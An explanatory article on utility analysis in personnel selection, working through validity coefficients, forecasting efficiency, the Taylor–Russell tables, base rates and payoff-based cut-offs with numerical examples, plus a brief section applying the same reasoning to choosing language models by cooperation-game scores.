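# Utility analysis: what a modest validity coefficient is worth in a selection decision

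## What a validity coefficient says and what a selection decision needs

Utility analysis is a set of methods from personnel psychology for estimating what a selection procedure is worth to the organisation that uses it. Employers took up standardised tests for hiring after the US Army tested its recruits in the First World War, and then had to judge whether a given test improved their choices enough to justify its use. The evidence for a test is usually a correlation between candidates' scores and their later performance, and it is usually modest. *The Utility of Selection for Military and Civilian Jobs* (Zeidner and Johnson, 1989), a review for the US Department of Defense, cites two surveys of tests as predictors of job performance, with average correlations of 0.22 and 0.28, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. Utility analysis uses such a correlation to estimate things a decision maker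 can act on, such as how many more of the new recruits will do well or how much more their work will be worth.

Suppose an employer has 1,000 candidates for 300 places, and a test whose scores correlate 0.30 with later performance. To decide whether to use the test, the employer has to know four things besides the correlation: how many candidates it can turn away, how many candidates would do well if hired without the test, how much more a good performer is worth than a poor one, and what the test costs.

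### The basic terms on one diagram

The *predictor* is the score the employer uses to select candidates. The *criterion* is the later outcome the employer cares about, such as a supervisor's rating or a year's sales. The two must be separate measurements. Bechtoldt (1951) argued that because selection is a forecast of success, success must be defined by attributes other than those used to select the candidates.

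The *validity coefficient*, r, is the correlation between predictor and criterion. It is easiest to interpret in *standard scores*, which give each measurement's distance from the pool's average in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. If r is 0.30, a candidate who scores one standard deviation above average on the test is expected to perform 0.30 standard deviations above average.

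Now imagine a scatter diagram with one dot for each of the 1,000 candidates. Test scores run along the bottom and later performance runs up the side. At r = 0.30 the dots form a fat cloud with a slight upward tilt, and many people would struggle to see the tilt at all. Draw a vertical line at the lowest score the employer will accept. Everyone to the right of it gets a place. Then draw a horizontal line at the lowest performance the employer would call a success. The lines cut the cloud into four groups, and if half the candidates are capable of succeeding, the counts come out roughly like this:

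| | Rejected (700) | Accepted (300) |
|---|---|---|
| Would succeed (500) | 308 erroneous rejections | 192 correct acceptances |
| Would fail (500) | 392 correct rejections | 108 erroneous acceptances |

The counts assume that both measurements follow the normal, bell-shaped curve and that performance rises with test score in a straight line.

Three proportions describe the table. The *selection ratio* is the share of candidates whom the employer accepts, here 300 in 1,000, or 30%. The *base rate* is the share who would succeed if the employer took them without the test, here 50%. The *success ratio* is the share of accepted candidates who succeed, here 192 in 300, or 64%. The test raises the success ratio from 50% to 64%. Only 44% of the rejected candidates would have succeeded.

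In practice, an employer never finds out how the people it turned away would have performed, so half of the diagram is blank. The method of measuring validity that Jensen (1980) regards as the most satisfactory solves most of this problem. The employer tests every candidate, keeps the scores secret, hires without regard to them, and later correlates them with performance. Few employers have the patience for this, and the shortcuts they take instead bias the coefficient.

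### Two readings that make a modest correlation look worthless

For much of the twentieth century psychologists judged validity coefficients by converting them into some other number, and the conversions were discouraging.

The more familiar conversion is to square the coefficient. This gives r², the share of the variance in the criterion that the predictor accounts for, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. A test with r = 0.30 accounts for 9% of the variance in performance. The other 91% is variance in performance that the test does not account for, but it can be misread as the share of the test that is noise.

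The older conversion is harsher. Imagine forecasting each candidate's performance with no test at all. The best available forecast is the pool's average for everybody, and the typical error is then one standard deviation of performance. With the test in hand, the forecaster can adjust each forecast up or down according to the score, and the typical error shrinks to √(1 − r²) standard deviations. Truman Kelley had named that quantity the coefficient of alienation in 1923. Five years later Clark Hull, a psychologist who worked on aptitude tests, subtracted it from 1 to get his *index of forecasting efficiency*:

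E = 1 − √(1 − r²)

E is the proportion by which the test reduces the typical forecasting error. For r = 0.30, the error falls from 1 to √0.91 ≈ 0.954, so E is a little under 5%.

| Validity coefficient (r) | Variance explained (r²) | Forecasting efficiency (E) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4% | 2% |
| 0.30 | 9% | 5% |
| 0.40 | 16% | 8% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 13% |

A test would need a validity of about 0.87 to cut prediction error in half, and no one selecting employees has a test like that. In *The Differentiation of Vocational Aptitude*, Hull (1930) said that most aptitude tests of the day correlated between 0.45 and 0.65 with the aptitude in question. This amounted to an efficiency, or reduction in prediction error, of only about 10% to 25%, and he said that probably nobody had ever built a test battery that exceeded 30%.

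The arithmetic is correct, but r² and E measure the same reduction in error on different scales, so low values of both are not two independent reasons to doubt the test. r² is the proportional reduction in the average squared error, and E is the proportional reduction in the square root of that average. For small correlations, E is roughly half of r².

Practitioners seem not to have fully trusted the index, E. Hubert Brogden, in a 1949 paper that Zeidner and Johnson quote at length, noted that psychologists seemed willing to recommend a test with a validity of 0.3. He thought they would have had to demand 0.60 or more if they had taken E seriously.

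### Forecasting one person and choosing among many

Hull was addressing people who advise individuals. The youth in his address wants to know which of perhaps fifty types of occupation suits him best, and he cares about the error in his own forecast because he has only one career. Suppose someone scores one standard deviation above average on a test with r = 0.30. The forecast puts this person's performance 0.30 standard deviations above average, with a typical error of 0.95 either way. About 38 in every 100 people with that score will turn out below average. A counsellor who told all of them that they had a talent for the work would mislead a good many, and E reflects this fairly. The same concern arises in orthodontics, where a computer program that works from measurements of a patient's head can be right on average but wrong for an individual patient. *Correlation and prediction* (1993),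 a paper in an orthodontics journal, argues for judging the accuracy of such programs by E rather than r².

The employer with 300 places, by contrast, needs the people it accepts to be better, on average, than the people it rejects. It does not need to know how any particular candidate will perform.

The same test can do that quite well. If the employer selects the 300 highest scorers out of 1,000, their *mean standard score* on the predictor is 1.16 standard deviations above the pool's average. This figure grows as the employer selects a smaller share of applicants. Multiplying it by r gives the group's expected performance, 0.30 × 1.16, or about 0.35 standard deviations above the pool's average. The 700 rejected candidates would average about 0.15 below it, so the two groups differ by about half a standard deviation in expected performance. Each individual forecast is still as inaccurate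 as E implies, but the errors run in both directions and mostly cancel over 300 people, leaving a chance error of only about 0.06 standard deviations in the group's average.

Many of the errors that go into E also make no difference to the decision, or are even welcome. Suppose the forecast for a candidate is slightly above average, the employer hires her, and she turns out to be brilliant. By the standard of E that is a large error, but the employer would like more like it. Among the candidates it accepts, the employer minds the errors that lead it to hire someone who fails, and how much it minds depends on the job. Zeidner and Johnson observe that an airline worries a great deal about hiring the wrong pilot and much less about the wrong baggage handler, while armed forces, which spend heavily on finding recruits, also worry about turning away good ones. Neither r² nor E reflects these differences,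 because both count errors of the same size as equally bad.

Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who applied decision theory to psychological testing, traced the habit of judging tests by their precision to the origins of measurement theory in surveying and astronomy. An astronomer wants to know a star's position, so any error is a loss. But a personnel officer is deciding who gets an offer, and precision helps her only as far as it improves those decisions.

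The indices also exaggerate how much better a stronger test is than a weaker one. Raising the validity from 0.20 to 0.40 quadruples r² and roughly quadruples E, but it only doubles the gain in the accepted group's average performance, because Brogden proved in 1946 that this gain is proportional to r.

Others had been moving toward the same view. When Hull proposed E in his 1928 book, he noted the importance of the selection ratio in a footnote. In 1939, Taylor and Russell argued in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests* that efficiency figures of 2% to 13% had made people unduly pessimistic about tests with validities of 0.20 to 0.50. Richardson, in *The Interpretation of a Test Validity Coefficient in Terms of Increased Efficiency*, defined a test's predictive efficiency as the total effectiveness of the group it selects compared with that of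 a group chosen by chance.

The value of a correlation of 0.30 depends on how selective the employer can be and how many of its candidates would succeed without the test. An employer that has to take every candidate gains nothing from a test, however valid, and one whose candidates would nearly all succeed gains very few extra successes. An organisation that makes hundreds of similar choices can expect a gain per choice close to the average, whereas someone who chooses once has the same expected gain but a result that depends heavily on luck.

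### The same question about AI models

A developer choosing a language model for a team of AI agents is also selecting from a pool of candidates, and researchers have begun to offer a test for the purpose. An *AI cooperation measure* scores how cooperatively a model behaves in set games, and the developer would use the score to forecast the model's behaviour in real tasks. In a public goods game, for example, each player decides how much of an allowance to keep and how much to put into a common pool that grows before the players share it out. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) scored 41 models on games of this sort in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, and they propose the scores as a quick screen before a costly deployment. The predictor is the game score, and the criterion is the quality of the work that a team of agents produces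 on a shared budget. The reason to look beyond general ability is that the capability benchmarks now used for deployment decisions were not designed to measure cooperation, according to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026). The same paper leaves open whether a model's behaviour in a game carries over to natural-language dealings with real money at stake. If such a score correlated 0.30 with the quality of a team's work, the developer would be in the employer's position, except that the employer fills 300 places and the developer may well choose a single model. Running that model on thousands of tasks does not average out the forecasting error, because a model that is worse than its game score suggested is likely to be worse on most of them.

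### Which method for which question

The right calculation depends on what the decision maker wants to know. If the outcome is simply success or failure and the decision maker wants the proportion of accepted candidates who will succeed, the Taylor–Russell tables give this success ratio for any combination of validity, selection ratio and base rate. The 64% in the example above comes from these tables.

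Often, though, performance varies by degree, and an excellent programmer is worth far more than a barely adequate one. The organisation then needs to know how much it gains from the average accepted candidate, in money or some other unit of worth, and whether that exceeds the cost of testing. To estimate this, the Brogden–Cronbach–Gleser model multiplies the expected gain in standard scores by *SDy*, the standard deviation of the value of performance across candidates, and subtracts the cost.

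The *binomial effect size display* conveys the size of a correlation to readers who don't know statistics. It is a two-by-two table in which the success rates are 50% plus and minus half of r, so a correlation of 0.30 appears as 65% against 35%. It doesn't take into account the selection ratio, base rate or costs, so the 65% is not a forecast for an employer's own recruits.

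## Counting successes among those selected: the Taylor–Russell tables

An employer can look up what share of its recruits will succeed. H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell, who worked at the Western Electric Company, printed eleven tables of such figures in their 1939 paper, each for a different base rate. In *Decision-Theoretic Approach to Personnel Selection*, a review for the US Air Force, Roach (1984) calls their method the first application of utility to personnel selection and probably the best known. Practitioners can still find the figures in *The Taylor-Russell Tables*, an appendix to the personnel handbook *Investing in People*.

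Taylor and Russell proposed judging a test by the share of the people it selects who will succeed, compared with the shares under a test of no validity and a perfect test at the same base rate and selection ratio. In their example, half of the present employees are satisfactory, the employer needs only the top-scoring 30% of applicants, and the test has a validity of 0.50. Of those selected, 74% will be satisfactory, compared with 50% under a test of no validity and 100% under a perfect one. The test therefore achieves 24 of the possible 50 percentage points of improvement, or nearly half. On Hull's index of forecasting efficiency, the same test scores 13%. If the employer needs only the top-scoring 10% of applicants, the share who will be satisfactory rises to 84%.

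### The procedure

1. Fix the line between success and failure on the criterion, such as completing a probationary year.
2. Estimate the base rate from a group that the test did not select. Taylor and Russell used the present workforce.
3. Set the selection ratio by dividing the number of places by the number of candidates.
4. Find the table for that base rate, the column for that selection ratio and the row for the test's validity coefficient.
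5. Read off the success ratio.
6. Subtract the base rate. The difference is the gain from using the test.

For the employer with 300 places, a success ratio of 64% is 14 percentage points higher than a random draw would give, which means 42 more successful recruits.

### The formula behind the tables

Let X be a candidate's standard score on the predictor and Y the same candidate's standard score on the criterion. Let x_c be the lowest predictor score the employer accepts and y_c the lowest performance it counts as a success. Then

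success ratio = P(X ≥ x_c and Y ≥ y_c) / P(X ≥ x_c)

The numerator is the share of all candidates who are both accepted and successful, and the denominator is the selection ratio. To get the numerator, Taylor and Russell assumed that X and Y follow a *bivariate normal distribution*, the extension of the bell curve to two correlated measurements, and took the probabilities from tables that the statistician Karl Pearson had published.

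A computer can now do this calculation in one line. The normal curve converts the selection ratio and the base rate into cut-offs. Accepting 30% puts x_c at 0.524, and a base rate of 50% puts y_c at 0. A bivariate normal function, such as pmvnorm in R or multivariate_normal.cdf in Python's SciPy library, then gives the joint probability. (The SciPy function returns the probability that both scores fall *below* two points, so the user enters −x_c and −y_c, which gives the same probability by symmetry.) With r = 0.50, the joint probability is 0.222, and dividing by 0.30 gives 0.74. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, the guide to an R package for selection problems, describes a function that does all of this from the three inputs. For a base rate of 0.50, a selection ratio of 0.20 and a validity of 0.35, it returns 0.697, compared with 0.70 in the printed table.

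The same assumptions give the chance of success for a single candidate with predictor score x:

P(success) = Φ((r·x − y_c) / √(1 − r²))

where Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the number in brackets. In the 1939 example, the last candidate to get a place scores 0.524, and the formula gives that person a 62% chance of success. The 74% is an average over everyone accepted. An employer thinking of adding a few places should therefore expect about 62% of the extra recruits to succeed, not 74%.

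The r in these formulas is the correlation between two graded measurements. If a validity study recorded performance only as pass or fail, its correlation with test scores will be lower than the one the tables need. When half the people pass, an underlying correlation of 0.30 appears as 0.24, and entering 0.24 in the tables understates the gain.

The opposite mistake comes from a shortcut. *Tests, Decisions and Outcomes*, a teaching chapter, calculates the share of candidates who are both accepted and successful as

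BR × SR + r × √(BR(1 − BR) × SR(1 − SR))

where BR is the base rate and SR the selection ratio. This is correct when r is a correlation between two yes-or-no variables, but the chapter applies it to an ordinary validity coefficient. In the 1939 example it gives a success ratio of 88% instead of 74%, and for a perfect test it gives 126%. With the base rate and the selection ratio both at 50%, it reduces to the binomial effect size display, which shows 65% for r = 0.30 where the tables give 60%.

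### What drives the gain

The printed values for a base rate of 50% show how much depends on the selection ratio.

| Selection ratio | r = 0.20 | r = 0.30 | r = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67% | 74% | 82% |
| 10% | 64% | 71% | 78% |
| 20% | 61% | 67% | 73% |
| 30% | 59% | 64% | 69% |
| 50% | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| 70% | 54% | 56% | 58% |
| 90% | 52% | 52% | 53% |

An employer that accepts nine candidates in ten gains almost nothing from any of these tests. Even a perfect test would raise its success ratio only to 56%, because the employer can reject only the worst tenth. The success ratio climbs faster as selection becomes stricter. At r = 0.30, reducing the share of candidates accepted from 30% to 20% adds three percentage points, and reducing it from 10% to 5% adds another three, although the reduction is half as large. Taylor and Russell found this acceleration for all validities below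 about 0.70. With stronger tests, the success ratio gets too close to 100% to keep rising faster.

The base rate matters just as much. The next table holds the selection ratio at 20%.

| Base rate | r = 0.20 | r = 0.30 | r = 0.40 | Gain at r = 0.30 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 10% | 12% | 5 |
| 10% | 15% | 19% | 22% | 9 |
| 30% | 40% | 46% | 51% | 16 |
| 50% | 61% | 67% | 73% | 17 |
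| 70% | 79% | 84% | 88% | 14 |
| 90% | 94% | 96% | 98% | 6 |
| 95% | 97% | 98% | 99% | 3 |

The gain peaks near the middle base rates because the same improvement in average performance moves more people over the threshold for success there. The top 20% of candidates have a mean standard score of 1.40, so at r = 0.30 their average performance is 0.42 standard deviations above the pool's in every row of the table. With a base rate of 50%, the threshold falls in the most crowded part of the performance distribution, so a small upward shift takes many people over it. With a base rate of 95%, nearly everyone is already over it, and with 5%, most people are too far below for the shift to take them over.

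The gains in these rows can also be read as proportional changes. At a base rate of 5%, a gain of five points doubles the number of successes per hundred recruits. At 95%, a gain of three points cuts failures from 5 in 100 to 2, which may be worth a great deal if a failure means a crashed aircraft.

### How strict selection makes up for a weak test

In the first table, a test with r = 0.20 gives a success ratio of 67% when the employer takes the top 5%, the same as a test with r = 0.50 when the employer has to take the top half. The ratios match because the two accepted groups have about the same expected average performance, which is the validity multiplied by the group's mean standard score on the test. This is 0.20 × 2.06 = 0.41 for the top 5% and 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40 for the top half.

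Taylor and Russell point out that, with a base rate of 50%, a test with r = 0.50 is more useful to an employer taking 20% of applicants than a perfect test is to one taking 65%. The success ratios are 78% and 77%, respectively. A perfect test ranks every good candidate above every bad one, but if only 50 applicants in 100 can do the job and the employer takes 65, at least 15 of them will fail.

This comparison concerns proportions, but an employer may care more about the number of successful recruits. Out of 1,000 applicants, the stricter employer ends up with about 156 successes and the other with 500. In teacher training, the larger number can matter more than the higher success rate. Owen and Li (1979), in *The Use of Cutting Scores in Selection Procedures*, quote David Farr's complaint that strict selection there would raise the success rate slightly but lose a large number of teachers.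 Strict selection also requires finding and testing many applicants, 6,000 of them to fill 300 places at a selection ratio of 5%.

The supply problem becomes clearer when an employer starts from a target success ratio. Owen and Li published a table that gives the share of candidates an institution can accept if it is to reach that target. Their example is a college that wants 95% of its students to graduate.

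| Share who would graduate without the test | Share it can accept at r = 0.30 | at r = 0.40 | at r = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.35% | 4.3% | 14% |
| 80% | 1.8% | 11% | 25% |
| 85% | 8.8% | 26% | 43% |
| 90% | 37% | 57% | 70% |

If 75% of applicants would graduate without any selection, a college using a test with a validity of 0.30 would have to reject more than 99 of every 100 applicants to reach the target. No college would do that, so the target is out of reach in practice. With a validity of 0.50, the college could reach it, but would still have to reject six of every seven applicants, most of whom would have graduated.

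### Testing the assumptions

The tables assume that predictor and criterion are jointly normal and that performance rises in a straight line with test score. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick, in a standard 1968 text on test theory that Owen and Li quote, said the assumption was certainly inaccurate in most testing applications and advised using the tables for perspective rather than precise values. Max Smith had warned in 1948 that scatterplots in vocational prediction are often triangular. For example, low scorers may nearly all do badly while high scorers do anything from badly to brilliantly. One correlation cannot then describe both ends, and the success ratio at a strict cut-off may be far from the printed value.

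An employer with records can check this assumption by sorting past recruits into fifths by test score and counting the successes in each. For r = 0.30 and a base rate of 50%, the tables imply success rates of about 67%, 57%, 50%, 43% and 33% from the top fifth to the bottom. If the observed rates are close to these, the assumption is accurate enough to use. If, for example, the top three fifths all succeed at 57%, the test can screen out weak candidates but can't help choose among strong ones, so selecting more strictly within those three fifths won't raise the success rate. With enough records, the employer can take its success ratio directly from these counts instead of from the tables.

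A lopsided performance measure is less of a problem than it looks, because stretching or squeezing the scale changes nobody's rank and so leaves the same people above the line. Owen and Li suggest transforming any non-normal measurement until it is roughly normal, then applying the method. The employer must recompute r on the transformed scores. The check by fifths is still worth doing, because two measurements can each be normal without being jointly normal.

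The tables assume that applicants resemble the people on whom the employer measured the base rate. Taylor and Russell called this the common assumption and did not discuss it further, but it is often doubtful. Present employees got through some earlier selection, and the worst of them have probably left, so their base rate is likely to be too high for the raw pool of applicants. This error affects the success ratio more than the gain. With r = 0.30 and a selection ratio of 20%, an employer that believes the base rate is 60% when it is really 40% will expect 76% of its recruits to succeed, but only 57% will. The gain over the base rate, however, is 16 points if the base rate is 60% and 17 if it is 40%. When the base rate is near the middle of the range, an employer can therefore trust the estimated gain even if it is unsure what share of its recruits will succeed.

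The validity coefficient usually comes from people the employer accepted and kept. Smith pointed out that such a coefficient is too small for the whole pool of applicants, so the tables understate the improvement. The two errors push the predicted success ratio in opposite directions, but they don't necessarily cancel.

Lord and Novick also objected that the tables treat the test as the only valid information about a candidate. A college generally knows an applicant's class standing too. If it already selects on that, the test's gain over random selection overstates what the test adds.

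The tables also assume top-down acceptance, in which the employer makes offers to the highest scorers and all of them accept. If half of those who receive offers decline, an employer with 1,000 candidates and 100 places has to make offers to the top 200. Its effective selection ratio rises from 10% to 20%, and at r = 0.30 with a base rate of 50%, its success ratio falls from 71% to 67%. The success ratio will be lower still if the better candidates are the ones who decline. Using a pass mark lowers it more than refused offers do. If the employer treats everyone in the top half as qualified and fills its 100 places from that group on grounds unrelated to performance, its success ratio is 60%, the same as for a selection ratio of 50%. Ignoring differences among those who passed loses about half the gain over the base rate.

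Even when all of this holds, the printed figure is an expected proportion. An employer that hires 20 people at a success ratio of 67% could plausibly have anywhere from 9 to 17 successes. Since 20 people drawn at random from the same pool would yield about 10, one small intake provides very little evidence about whether the test works.

The inputs are also uncertain. A correlation of 0.30 from a study of 100 people has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.11 to 0.47. At a base rate of 50% and a selection ratio of 20%, the success ratio could then be anywhere from 56% to 76%. To allow for this, Owen and Li replace the estimated correlation and base rate with the lower ends of their confidence intervals and set a stricter cut-off to match. They concede that this is practical only if the pool is much larger than the group to be selected.

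### The objection to splitting performance in two

All of this depends on dividing workers into successes and failures, and the most serious criticism of the method is that this division discards the differences within each group. Schmidt, Hunter and colleagues (1979) repeat this point from Cronbach and Gleser in *Impact of Valid Selection Procedures on Work-Force Productivity*. The tables count a programmer who barely meets the standard and one who does the work of three as one success each. So if a test raises the average performance of the successful group, that part of its value does not appear in the success ratio.

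Schmidt and colleagues also object that the choice of where to draw the line is arbitrary. The second table above shows how much this can matter for a test with r = 0.30 and a selection ratio of 20%. A manager who considers half the workforce satisfactory will report a gain of 17 points, while one who considers 95% satisfactory will report a gain of 3 points for the same recruits. If the two managers report failures instead, the ranking reverses. The first has cut failures by about a third, from 50% to 33%, and the second by more than half, from 5% to 2%. Under either definition, the recruits' average performance is 0.42 standard deviations above the pool's, and the continuous model of Brogden, Cronbach and Gleser puts a value on that difference.

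However, in a passage from their 1957 book that Owen and Li quote, Cronbach and Gleser said that the tables are the more appropriate method when all successful people contribute equally to the institution. In other cases, they thought the results were best taken as a rough approximation to the continuous relation.

Programmers rarely contribute equally, but some decisions do have a pass-or-fail outcome. The guide to the R package lists probation, certification and staying in a job beyond a fixed period. A nursing school doesn't set the pass mark for the licensing examination its graduates must take, and a graduate who fails by one point cannot practise. The school therefore needs to know the proportion who pass, which an average examination score would obscure. It might still use the continuous model for a different question, such as how good its graduates are as nurses.

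A reasonable test of the line between success and failure is whether it would exist if nobody were evaluating the selection procedure. The pass mark on a licensing exam would, but the cutoff for a supervisor's rating of "satisfactory" often would not. An employer that has only such ratings should at least calculate the gain for two or three positions of the line before quoting any of the results.

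### Several tests with separate cut-offs

The 1939 tables take a single score. An employer with two tests can combine them into a weighted total and use the tables as before, but some institutions set a minimum on each test. A college, for example, may require one mark in verbal ability and another in mathematics. *Improving the Use of Educational Tests as Selection Tools* (Thomas, Owen and Gunst, 1977) extended the tables to this case. The method needs the correlation between the two tests as well as the validity of each. The success ratio becomes the probability of clearing both cut-offs and succeeding, divided by the probability of clearing both cut-offs. The idea extends to any number of tests, and software now handles the computation that was once an obstacle.

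In an example from their paper, which the guide to the R package reproduces, the base rate is 60%, each test has a validity of 0.70, and the two tests correlate 0.50. If the college sets equal cut-offs so that 20% of applicants clear both, each test alone passes about 35% of applicants, and about 97% of those admitted succeed. If it lowers the cut-offs so that half the applicants clear both, the success ratio falls to 87%.

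Validities of 0.70 are far above what most employers will see. The guide gives a more typical example, with validities of 0.40 and 0.35, a correlation of 0.30 between the tests and a base rate of 50%. If each cut-off passes the top half, 30% of candidates pass both tests and 71% of them succeed. Accepting the top 30% on the better test alone would give a success rate of 69%, so the second test adds about two percentage points. Combining the two scores with the best weights would give about 72%.

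The weighted total does slightly better because it lets a candidate make up for a weak score on one test with a strong score on the other, and under this model such candidates are likely to succeed. *Difficulties in evaluating the predictive validity of selection tests* contrasts this compensatory method with multiple hurdles, which guarantee a level of performance on every test. Separate cut-offs therefore make sense when strength in one ability cannot make up for a shortfall in another, as with a pilot's judgement and eyesight. Otherwise, an employer who uses them gives up a little accuracy for a simpler rule.

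## When failures are rare or errors cost unequal amounts

An employer may use a test to keep out the few people who would do serious damage, and care much less about how well everyone else performs. For example, an airline wants to avoid hiring a pilot who would make a fatal mistake, and a developer may want to avoid deploying an AI agent that would do harm. Such an employer accepts nearly everyone, and the relevant base rate is the share of candidates who would fail if accepted.

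### A screen for one failure in twenty

Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates, or 5%, would fail badly, and the employer rejects the 100 who score lowest on a test with a validity of 0.30. The Taylor–Russell tables count successes among the highest scorers, but they also cover this case because the normal model is symmetrical. Reversing both scales of the scatter diagram turns the lowest tenth on the test into the highest tenth, and the worst 5% of performers into the best 5%, without changing the counts. The employer can therefore look up a base rate of 5% and a selection ratio of 10%. The tables give 12%, which is the share of rejected candidates who would have failed badly.

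| | Rejected (100) | Accepted (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Would fail (50) | 12 | 38 |
| Would not fail (950) | 88 | 862 |

The screen catches 12 of the 50 failures, or 24%, where rejecting 100 people at random would catch five. It lowers the failure rate among those accepted from 5% to about 4.2%. For each failure it catches, it rejects about seven people who would not have failed.

The employer could also look up the accepted group directly, using a base rate of 95% and a selection ratio of 90%. The printed success ratio is 96%, but it is rounded, so the failure rate could be anywhere from 3.5% to 4.5%. When failures are rare, it is better to start from the rejected group.

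### Fewer mistakes by accepting everyone

The employer should drop this test if the only goal is to make fewer mistakes. If the employer accepts everyone, it is wrong about 50 candidates in 1,000, or 5%. If it uses the test, it is wrong about 126, or 12.6%, because it still accepts 38 who fail and also rejects 88 who would not have failed.

Meehl and Rosen (1955) gave the classic statement of this problem in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, writing about diagnosis in psychiatric clinics. They argued that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. They complained that reports on clinical tests almost never gave the base rates, so readers could not tell whether a test met this standard.

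When failures are rare, it is hard for a screen to reduce the total number of mistakes. Compared with accepting everyone, a screen changes the decision only for the people it rejects. Rejecting someone who would have failed prevents a mistake, while rejecting a sound candidate adds one, so the total falls only if more than half of those rejected would have failed. With a validity of 0.30 and a failure rate of 5%, a candidate's chance of failing reaches one half only at a score about 5.5 standard deviations below average, and about one candidate in 50 million scores that low.

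A much stronger test can have the same problem. *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem* (Vrieze, 2016) describes a scale from the MMPI, a widely used personality inventory, that flagged every true case at one cut-off. When 45% of people were cases, the scale classified 82% of people correctly, compared with 55% for assuming that nobody was a case. When only 16% were cases, the scale classified 74% correctly, compared with 84% for the same assumption.

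People overlook this partly because they confuse two percentages. The screen in the worked example catches 24% of failures, which is its *sensitivity*, but only 12% of those it rejects would have failed. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen noticed that their colleagues tended to treat such figures as the same. The two can differ greatly. Vrieze describes a test that detects 87.5% of patients with a disease and correctly clears 90% of those without it. A patient who tests positive has a 74% chance of having the disease in a clinic where a quarter of patients have it, but only an 8% chance where 1% do.

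Bayes' rule connects the two percentages. Westbury (2010), in *Bayes' Rule for Clinicians*, sets out the algebra, which Meehl and Rosen only alluded to. The rule is simplest in odds. Before the test, the odds that a candidate will fail are 1 to 19. A candidate who would fail is about 2.6 times as likely to score in the bottom tenth as one who would not (24% against 9%). Multiplying the odds by 2.6 gives about 1 to 7.3 for a candidate who scores there, which matches the 12 failures and 88 sound candidates in the table.

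### Putting a value on each outcome

Counting errors gives a crashed aircraft the same weight as a wrongly rejected applicant. Vrieze gives the example of a patient who has a plan for suicide but denies any intention of carrying it out, and whose risk is about 1%. He uses made-up weights for the two possible errors. If a death counts as 225 and a needless hospital stay as 100, the expected loss is 2.25 for sending the patient home and 99 for admission. If they count as 1,000 and 1, the figures are 10 and 0.99, and the doctor should admit the patient. The risk is 1% in both cases, and the doctor would make fewer errors by never admitting anyone.

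To include these costs, the employer needs a *payoff table*, which gives the value of each of the four outcomes. Curtis (1967) developed the method for the US Navy's technical schools in *The Application of Decision Theory and Scaling Methods to Selection Test Evaluation*.

| | Reject | Accept |
|---|---|---|
| Would fail | a | b |
| Would not fail | c | d |

Only the difference within each row affects the comparison, because no decision about a candidate can move that person from one row to the other. Let C = a − b, the cost of accepting someone who will fail instead of rejecting them. Let W = d − c, the cost of rejecting someone sound instead of accepting them. Compared with accepting everyone, screening the 1,000 candidates gains

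12C − 88W − the cost of testing

If testing is free, the screen is worth using when a failure costs more than about seven times as much as a wrongful rejection. The exact threshold for C/W is 88/12, or about 7.3 (7.2 before the counts are rounded). In general, the break-even ratio is (1 − q)/q, where q is the share of rejected candidates who would have failed. The ratio is 19 for a test with no validity, and about 10, 5 and 4 for validities of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.50.

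Once the table includes dollar costs, the employer can also work out the most it should pay for the test. If a failure costs $20,000 and a wrongful rejection costs $2,000, the screen saves between $60,000 and $70,000 per 1,000 candidates. The test would cost more than it saves if its price were above about $65 per candidate.

A test's value depends on what the employer would do without it. In Curtis's illustration, 100 men go through electronics training and 80 graduate. A test would have accepted 65 of them, including 60 of the graduates, and rejected the other 20 graduates along with 15 men who failed. The values are 10 for accepting a graduate, −8 for rejecting one, 12 for rejecting a man who fails and −6 for accepting one. The test's decisions are worth 590 in total. Choosing 65 men at random would be worth 302, so Curtis puts the value of the test at 288. But accepting all 100 would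 be worth 680, because each error of either kind lowers the total by 18 and the test wrongly rejects 20 men to avoid 15 failures. The test is therefore valuable if the school has only 65 places, since random choice is then the right comparison, but a school that could train everyone would do better without it, at least at this cut-off.

Something similar happens when an employer must fill a fixed number of places, because it has to replace each person it rejects and the replacement may fail too. To fill 900 places without screening, it recruits 900 people, of whom 45 fail. With the screen, it has to find 1,000 candidates, and 38 of the 900 it hires fail. Finding 100 more candidates therefore avoids seven failures, so the screen saves money only if a failure costs more than about 14 times as much as finding and testing one extra candidate, even before counting the cost of testing the first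 900.

### Setting the cut-off by the marginal candidate

A screen that is better than accepting everyone may still reject too many people. The figure of 7.3 is based on the average rejected candidate, who has a 12% chance of failing. A candidate who scores just below the cut-off has only a 9.3% chance of failing, so the decision to reject that candidate has to be assessed separately.

If a candidate's chance of failing is p, rejecting them saves pC on average and costs (1 − p)W. The two are equal when

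p = W / (W + C)

The employer should reject everyone whose chance of failing is higher than W/(C + W), where C is the cost of a failure and W is the cost of a wrongful rejection, and accept everyone else. Curtis derives the same rule in terms of odds, accepting a candidate if the odds of success are greater than C/W. A cut-off at the bottom tenth is best only if a failure costs about 9.7 times as much as a wrongful rejection, because the marginal candidate's odds of success are about 9.7 to 1.

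Suppose accepting someone who fails does eight times as much harm as rejecting someone who would have succeeded. Rejecting the bottom tenth of 1,000 candidates is then better than accepting everyone, but rejecting only the lowest 55 is better still. The next 45 include four or five who would fail and about 41 who would not, so rejecting them turns away about nine sound candidates for each failure avoided, which does more harm than the failure would.

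The best cut-off moves quickly as the cost of a failure rises. These figures are for r = 0.30 and a failure rate of 5%:

| Cost of a failure, in wrongful rejections | Reject if the chance of failing exceeds | Share of candidates rejected | Share of failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | 0.8% | 3% |
| 8 | 11.1% | 5.5% | 15% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 11% | 26% |
| 15 | 6.3% | 27% | 51% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 43% | 68% |

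An employer using a weak test has to reject a large part of the pool to catch most of the failures. In the last row, an employer without a test would do better to hire nobody than everyone, because the average candidate's 5% chance of failing is too high. An employer that finds this absurd has probably set the cost of a wrongful rejection too low.

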